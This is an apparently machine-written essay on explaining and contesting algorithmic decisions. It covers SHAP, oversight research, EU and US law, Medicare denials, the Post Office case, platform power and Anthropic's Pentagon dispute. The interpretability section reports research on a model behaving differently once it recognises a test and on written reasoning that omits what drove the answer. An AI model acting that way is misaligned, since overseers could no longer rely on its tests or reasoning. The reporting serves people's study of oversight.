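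The lender's rule is simple enough that Nora wouldn't need either explanation if she had the formula. In a trained model, the effect of a loan may depend on income, age and many other things, so nobody can see it just by looking at the model. A common method called SHAP estimates the effects by swapping the applicant's facts for those of other people in different orders and averaging the results. With 30 facts there are more than a billion combinations, so the software usually takes shortcuts. The swapping can also produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old who has lived at the same address for 25 years.

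A dishonest company could design a model to mislead the software used to explain it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when scoring real people, but not when scoring the artificial cases that explanation software generates. The software then often named a harmless factor as the most important one. A regulator should therefore test the model on real cases and not rely only on the company's explanations.

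### Whether explanations help people judge

An explanation may also be meant for the caseworker who decides whether to follow a program's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from a program that was about as accurate as they were. The program's advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy beyond what showing the program's confidence level achieved. Explanations made people more likely to accept the program's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

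Seeing how a model works doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see how a model with only a few factors worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

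Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants had to find the way out of a maze, and a program suggested an exit that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. Someone who sees the suggested route drawn on the maze can quickly check whether it goes through a wall.

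The results may differ because only some explanations contain a fact that people can check. A caseworker who reads that a second adult is registered at the claimant's address can check this, and may discover that he moved out last year. If she reads only that "address history" added eight points to the risk score, she has nothing to check, but she may trust the score more because it came with a reason.

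In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference. Many such experiments use short tasks with little at stake. Caseworkers who see the same program every day might learn when to distrust it, or they might stop reading the explanations.

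### Looking inside large models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal pattern that stood for Texas and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas pattern helped cause the original answer and didn't just accompany it.

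The same research shows why it is risky to ask a model for its reasons. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it fluently described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. But it had used one set of calculations to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. The researchers could tell that the description was wrong because they had full access to the model, which a claimant or her lawyer wouldn't have.

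These methods work only some of the time. The researchers reported that their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to narrower problems where they could measure progress. Amodei is more hopeful, and wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. As of 2026, researchers can trace parts of some calculations and find some warning signs, but they are still far from fully explaining why a large model recommended refusing a particular person.

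Oversight is also harder if a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure would end the secrecy of a risk score like COMPAS, but that overseers can't learn how a recent model will behave outside a test even from full access to its weights and training records. The wider argument relies on one author's ratings of six arrangements for governing AI, which Rost offers as hypotheses.

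Interpretability may help people understand these systems. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found internal patterns associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Ordinary testing had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and the researchers discovered this only by altering its internal workings.

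Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. But the reasoning can omit what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning included this only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has become less useful for monitoring the model. A benefits agency that gives a claimant such reasoning as the explanation for a refusal may be giving her a plausible account that leaves out the real reason, so a caseworker should first find grounds for the refusal in the claimant's own file.

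## Whether people can contest algorithmic decisions

Knowing the reasons for a decision doesn't get it changed. A successful challenge usually needs all of these:

- Notice that somebody has made a decision and that software played a part in it. The people SyRI flagged did not get this.
- Reasons specific enough to answer.
- Time to reply, and often help from a lawyer, doctor or adviser.
- A reviewer who has the power to change the result and is willing to use it.
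- Correction for other people whom the same fault has harmed. Robodebt recipients who won at a tribunal did not achieve this.

### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a COMPAS risk assessment that rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

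Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The judges pointed out that he could check the accuracy of his answers to the 21 questions listed in the report, including how often the police had arrested him (12 times). But if he had found that the true number was 11, he could not have worked out whether the mistake had changed his score. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS took account of a defendant's sex.

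The court allowed judges to keep considering the scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, such as that the company keeps the weighting secret and that some studies have raised questions about racial bias.

Such warnings may not achieve much. Loomis's report already said that the scores weren't intended to determine whether someone goes to prison, and the judge still cited them when he refused probation. A judge who is warned that a score may be biased still doesn't know how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS" had been a significant problem. The court had refused, over her objection, to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool.

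The trial judge said later that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores, and this weighed heavily against Loomis. The judge's claim may be true, but nobody could test it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Loomis had notice, a lawyer and a court that could have ordered a new sentencing hearing, but he never got reasons he could check.

### What counts as a decision in Europe

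Article 22 of the GDPR limits significant decisions that software makes alone, and Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Companies might hope to avoid both articles by splitting the work, so that one calculates a score and another acts on it.

A lender rejected an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it had weighted the applicant's data and argued that only the lender had made a decision, according to National Law Review. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.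 The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

The court set no threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score surely meets the test, but one that refuses 60% might not, and an applicant is unlikely to know how often her bank refuses people with low scores. The ruling also might not cover a score that only selects people for investigation, since an agency can say that an investigation has no significant effect by itself.

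### What a company has to explain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as insufficient. Her credit score was good, according to Recent ECL's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain the assessment properly, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to do.

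According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the ruling, the agency must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Nora learned from this kind of explanation that she needed €300 more income. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few customers could follow it.

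If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This procedure is close to Pasquale's proposal for confidential inspection. Governments may not pass a general rule that trade secrets override her rights. The GDPR doesn't apply to criminal sentencing, but under a similar rule the Wisconsin judges could have examined Northpointe's method even if Loomis could not.

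The customer had to go to the data protection regulator, two Austrian courts and the CJEU to establish what kind of explanation she was entitled to. Few people would do that for a €10 contract, though the ruling now helps others who ask for an explanation.

### The AI Act and the delay

Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a gap when a person makes the final decision but software strongly influences it. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people a right to an explanation if such a decision significantly harms them and the software's use is classed as high-risk. High-risk uses include many in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Article 86 does not give people a right to have the decision reversed.

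The EU has postponed much of the law this right depends on. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, delayed the duties for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may apply already. But it relies on the postponed chapter to define which uses are high-risk, so it isn't clear whether people can use it before December 2027. Even if they can, organisations don't yet have to keep the records or arrange the human oversight that would make an explanation reliable.

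In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 itself as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. Under the new wording, a company could automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could make it. The Omnibus that took effect in July did not make this change, which needs separate approval from the European Parliament and national governments. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, loosened its version in a 2025 law.

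### National security

The AI Act doesn't cover systems that governments use exclusively for national security, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI has a similar exemption. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) points out that EU law doesn't define national security precisely. The CJEU has set some limits. For instance, governments may order the indiscriminate storage of communications data only for a limited time, and only if the threat to national security is "genuine and present or foreseeable".

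There are good reasons not to tell a suspected terrorist that an algorithm has flagged him, but governments have also cited national security to keep much more ordinary systems secret. Serbia's government refused on these grounds when its equality commissioner asked to see an algorithm used in distributing welfare benefits. Spain's government gave the same reason after Civio, a campaign group, asked in 2018 for the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The Supreme Court did not order the government to provide access until 2025.

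Both systems predate the AI Act, so they don't show how governments will use its exemption. Access to BOSCO's code doesn't by itself get anyone help with their electricity bill, but Civio can now look for faults that affect thousands of people and that no one could have found from their own refusal letter.

### Colorado and New York City

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers.

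Colorado's old AI law would have required companies to assess the impact of their systems and take steps to prevent discrimination. The new one drops both duties, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports that companies must now give notice and keep records, and that people can ask for an explanation, corrections and human review. These rights help people who suspect a mistake and have time to pursue it, but the dropped duties would also have protected people who never complained.

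New York City passed a law on hiring software in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools must publish an independent bias audit each year and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The city has promised to adopt most of his recommendations.

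Earlier research had found little sign of compliance. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted the required notice. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the others may not have been breaking it. In a statement reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the comptroller's office said that applicants often don't know when AI has screened them.

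### Most refusals are never appealed

Much better data on appeals exist for American health insurance than for most government agencies. In 2024, about 33 million people were in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers manage Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. For many treatments, the patient's doctor must first ask the insurer for approval. Insurers increasingly use software to handle these requests, but the data cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm played a part.

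The figures for all services come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Those for nursing care after a hospital stay come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The last column is the share of refusals that people appeal multiplied by the share of appeals that succeed.

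| | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

So appeals overturned fewer than one in ten refusals in 2024, some of them only in part. Nobody appealed about 3.6 million others.

The 80.7% success rate covers only the refusals that were appealed. Out of every 1,000 refusals, 115 led to an appeal, of which 93 succeeded and 22 failed, and the other 885 were never tested. If the appeals were decided correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 were right, to 97.8%, if all 885 were wrong. The untested refusals may be wrong less often, because doctors probably appeal when they have a strong case or can supply a missing document, but some patients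 with strong cases may be too ill to appeal.

Finding out how many refusals are wrong requires looking beyond the ones patients appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* examined a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, and so probably should have been approved. That share is far below the success rate of appeals, which was over 80% in 2019. But patients appealed only 7.5% of refusals that year, so appeals reversed only about 6% of all refusals. Even if every successful appeal had concerned a wrong refusal, about half of the wrong refusals would have stood. This estimate is rough, because the sample covered 15 large insurers for one week, while the appeal figures cover the whole market for a year.

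The same confusion appears in a lawsuit that families brought against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm with an error rate of over 90% to cut off care, and they base this figure on how often appeals succeeded. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and a judge let part of the case proceed in 2025. The inspector general found that when naviHealth's refusals of nursing-facility admission were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of them. This is a good reason to investigate the company, but it doesn't show that 97% of all its refusals were wrong.

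KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that patients appealed. These newer figures are less useful because the rules didn't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate the share of all refusals that were reversed. They also cover fewer insurers than the 2024 data, so they don't prove that appeals have become less successful.

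Outside review may also affect how often insurers reverse their refusals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent body. In two other kinds of American health insurance, where this doesn't happen, insurers reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed refusals. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may review more carefully when they know an outsider will check. But the patients and treatments also differ, and even within Medicare Advantage the rate depends on the service. The American Hospital Association cites reversal rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals.

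### Whether human reviewers notice mistakes

Many laws rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes before anyone has to appeal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage this and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He warned that a human reviewer can make a faulty system look safe and end up taking the blame for it. In his view, before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that its human oversight works.

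Newer experiments mostly support him. In a 2025 study by Alexandre Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow recommendations from a program that discriminated as from a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with recommendations from an AI. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time. Both experiments used hypothetical hiring or lending decisions.

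Reviewers who overrule a program don't always improve on its decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of real bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. An agency therefore learns little about whether its oversight works by counting how often its staff disagree with the software.

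*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the risk tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view of the risk.

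An appeal can give a reviewer the same advantage, because the person affected can point to a fact that the software missed. This may partly explain why insurers reverse so many of their own refusals, and it suggests that agencies should ask people for their side before acting, when mistakes are much easier to correct.

### When a group won after individuals had lost

Britain's Post Office scandal shows that a group can contest decisions that individuals can't contest alone. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office made its branch managers use Horizon, an ordinary accounting system with no AI or risk scores. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the branch manager. Over the years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon's figures.

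Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire, said the software was at fault. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he defended himself without a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and an individual branch manager had no way to get that evidence.

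In 2017 the former branch manager Alan Bates led a group, which grew to 555 people, in suing the Post Office. Their lawyers obtained the manufacturer's log of known errors, and their experts could compare faults across branches. In December 2019 the Post Office settled for about £58 million, and a judge ruled days later that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls and had done so in some branches. Lawyers and the investors who had funded the case took most of the money, leaving the claimants roughly £20,000 each.

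The ruling allowed some of the convicted to appeal successfully, but many never tried. In 2024, after a television drama made the scandal famous, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions at once. By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation, much of it to people who had not joined the lawsuit.

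## Whether informational power is concentrating, and whether it moves politics

Lee Castleton lost to the Post Office partly because he couldn't get the records of Horizon's faults. Many writers think this sort of advantage is passing to fewer and fewer organisations, but no single number can confirm it, because organisations hold different kinds of informational power. A tax office has detailed data about nearly everyone, but it may rent its computers from a cloud company and has no say in what people read. The social network X decides which posts its users see first, but it knows much less than the tax office about what they earn.

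### Data, computers and attention

The search figures in the table come from Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates the shares of the cloud market, in which companies rent computing power over the internet. Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues compiled the supercomputer figures for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Similarweb counts visits to websites, the research group Epoch AI compares models, and Pew asks Americans where they get their news.

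| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Google's share of American searches | 80% (2009) | Nearly 90% (2020) |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google's share of the cloud market | About 64% (2021) | About 63% (2025) |
| Companies' share of the computing power in known AI supercomputers | 40% (2019) | 80% (2025) |
| ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites | About 87% (January 2025) | About 65% (January 2026) |
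| How far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones | About a year (2024) | About three months (2025) |
| American adults who regularly get news on TikTok | 3% (2020) | 20% (2025) |

Google's control over search data has grown. Judge Mehta found that it receives nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and each search helps it learn which results people want. In September 2025 he refused to break the company up but ordered it to share some of this data with competitors. Both sides appealed. Sharing the data would reduce Google's advantage, but it would also let more companies know what people search for unless the safeguards work.

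The big three cloud companies have kept a little under two-thirds of the market for years, though Google has gained on Amazon. Ownership of the computers used to train AI has changed much more. Governments and universities owned most of the known capacity in 2019, but companies own most of it now. The data cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. If the trend is real, academics who want to study large models increasingly have to ask companies for computers.

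OpenAI says that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Its share of website visits fell during 2025 because rivals grew faster, especially Google's Gemini. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. ChatGPT alone contributed about 7,600 in January 2025 and 4,200 a year later, so the market became less concentrated but stayed far above 1,800. By comparison, the three cloud companies together contribute about 1,400 to the total for the cloud market.

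Models are spreading faster than the computers that run them. The maker of an open model publishes its trained weights, so others can run it without permission. The estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come from different methods, and a model can do better on tests than in real use, but a gap of months is small compared with the years a government may take to buy a system. Individuals gain less from open models than companies and states do. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has 16. Many users of open models will therefore rent computers from the same three cloud companies.

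Attention has spread across more apps. TikTok's share of the news audience rose sharply, while Facebook's hardly changed, from 36% in 2020 to 38% in 2025. But both apps use programs to select what users see, and control of such a program can change hands for political reasons. In January 2026, under an American law that threatened the app with a ban, TikTok's Chinese owner handed its American business to a new company whose main investors include the software firm Oracle. The new company said it would retrain the video-ranking program on American users' data.

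### Whether a feed changes political opinions

In 2023 Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to use one of its two feeds, assigned at random, for seven weeks. The chronological feed shows recent posts from accounts the user follows, while the algorithmic feed picks posts the user is predicted to find interesting, including some from accounts they don't follow. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, published in *Nature* in 2026, compares what the two groups thought and did afterwards.

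People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They also became more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. They didn't change which party they identified with or become noticeably more hostile to the other side.

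Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The likely reason is that the algorithm had shown people more posts by conservative activists, and some users had begun to follow them. Those activists' posts then still appeared in the chronological feed.

That asymmetry affects how to interpret the largest earlier experiments. Around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave a chronological feed to a random selection of more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that these people spent less time on the apps but showed no detectable change in polarisation or political knowledge. The experiment switched off an algorithm that people had already used for years, so it couldn't show how the algorithm had affected them when they first used it. Switching off X's algorithm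 had no effect on opinions either. Many people nonetheless took the Meta result as evidence that algorithms don't affect politics.

Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation at the time of the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the academics had therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that restricted misinformation more than usual. In a related experiment, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance.

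The X experiment has limits too. The algorithmic feed is the default, so the people who started with the chronological one were a minority and may have been unusual. The results come from one platform in one summer, and they don't show that anybody at X intended them. A program designed only to hold people's attention could favour conservative posts because users respond to them more. None of these experiments could measure what happens when everyone gets the same feed, because politicians and journalists may change what they write to suit the ranking.

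Outsiders can sometimes test a feed without the owner's help. Before the 2024 election, Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. For ten days, one group saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents, and another saw more. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about as much in the second. The effect is small, but a platform could make the same kind of ranking change for all its users in an afternoon.

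### Whether a chatbot could swing an election

Feeds mostly choose among things that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot can answer a voter's particular objection. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, released the preprint *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. In the study, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

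The donations are important because they are actions, and most persuasion studies only ask people what they think. But the effect may not carry over to voting. Someone can donate within a minute of being persuaded, whereas a voter may have weeks to forget a conversation and hear the other side. A charity also usually has no opponent arguing against it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier and larger study, gives a better idea of how long such effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 models and rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive version moved their ratings by about 16 points on average. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a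 month later. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, but the methods that made the models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, at least in a campaign they have followed for months. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, tested chatbots before the 2024 American election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland.

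Suppose a campaign in a state with five million voters persuades 5% of them, or 250,000 people, to talk to its chatbot, with a four-point effect. Suppose also that each point means one more vote per 100 people, which is generous, since somebody who dislikes a candidate slightly less will usually still vote against her. If 40% of the effect lasts until polling day, the campaign gains 1.6 votes per 100 people, or 4,000 votes. If those voters all switch from the opponent, the margin changes by 8,000. Even this optimistic estimate is smaller than Joe Biden's 2020 margin in Georgia, one of the closest states, which he won by 11,779 votes out of about five million. The opponent could also offset some of the gain with a chatbot of their own.

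Studies of real campaigns give more reason to doubt that informational power moves politics. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, post and advertising. Their best estimate was that these had no effect on people's choice of candidate in American general elections. Real voters can ignore a campaign, whereas participants in a chatbot experiment agree to talk about politics and are paid for it.

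An assistant that people already use would not have this problem, because they come to it with their own questions. A slight political slant in a company's assistant could reach far more people than any canvasser, and they would not know that anyone was campaigning. A small change at one company can alter an assistant's political answers. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's instructions without permission. Users noticed quickly because the answers were so strange, but a change that made one party sound slightly more reasonable might take careful testing to detect.

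The experiments at X are strong evidence that control of attention can change opinions, but they don't show that anyone has decided a national election this way. The effects are usually a few points or less, rivals can push in the other direction, and few people change their party. The measures of concentration matter here because a platform with no serious rival would face less opposing influence.

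### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Owning a widely used model also gives a company some power over the governments that buy it. Anthropic tried to use that power against American mass surveillance, in line with Amodei's January essay. Its largest military customer then tried to punish the company.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not treat these prohibitions as a security problem. They gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200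 million.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI allowed new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

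Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

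Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report. In early March Hegseth issued formal designations under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

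The Pentagon's argument deserves to be taken seriously, especially by anyone who worries about power in the hands of a few companies. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Many people who approve of Anthropic's two limits would not want its executives to decide which wars the army may fight.

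Officials also complained of opacity. A Pentagon memo warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and in July government lawyers told the court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The judges who struck down the law behind SyRI had criticised a government for much the same opacity.

But once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it can't change the model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon types into it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. Anthropic's lack of control answered the fear of sabotage, but it also meant that the company could not detect or stop a breach of its two limits. Those limits were only promises in a contract, and the public could not check whether anyone kept them.

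### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She rejected what she called the "Orwellian" idea that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law before her, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.

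The government's conduct counted heavily against it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official whose memo had called Anthropic hostile emailed Amodei about a new contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, notes that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means, and that by June it had completed about two-thirds of its move to competitors such as OpenAI and Google.

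The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that one company's financial risk was "relatively contained", while suspending the designation would have judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

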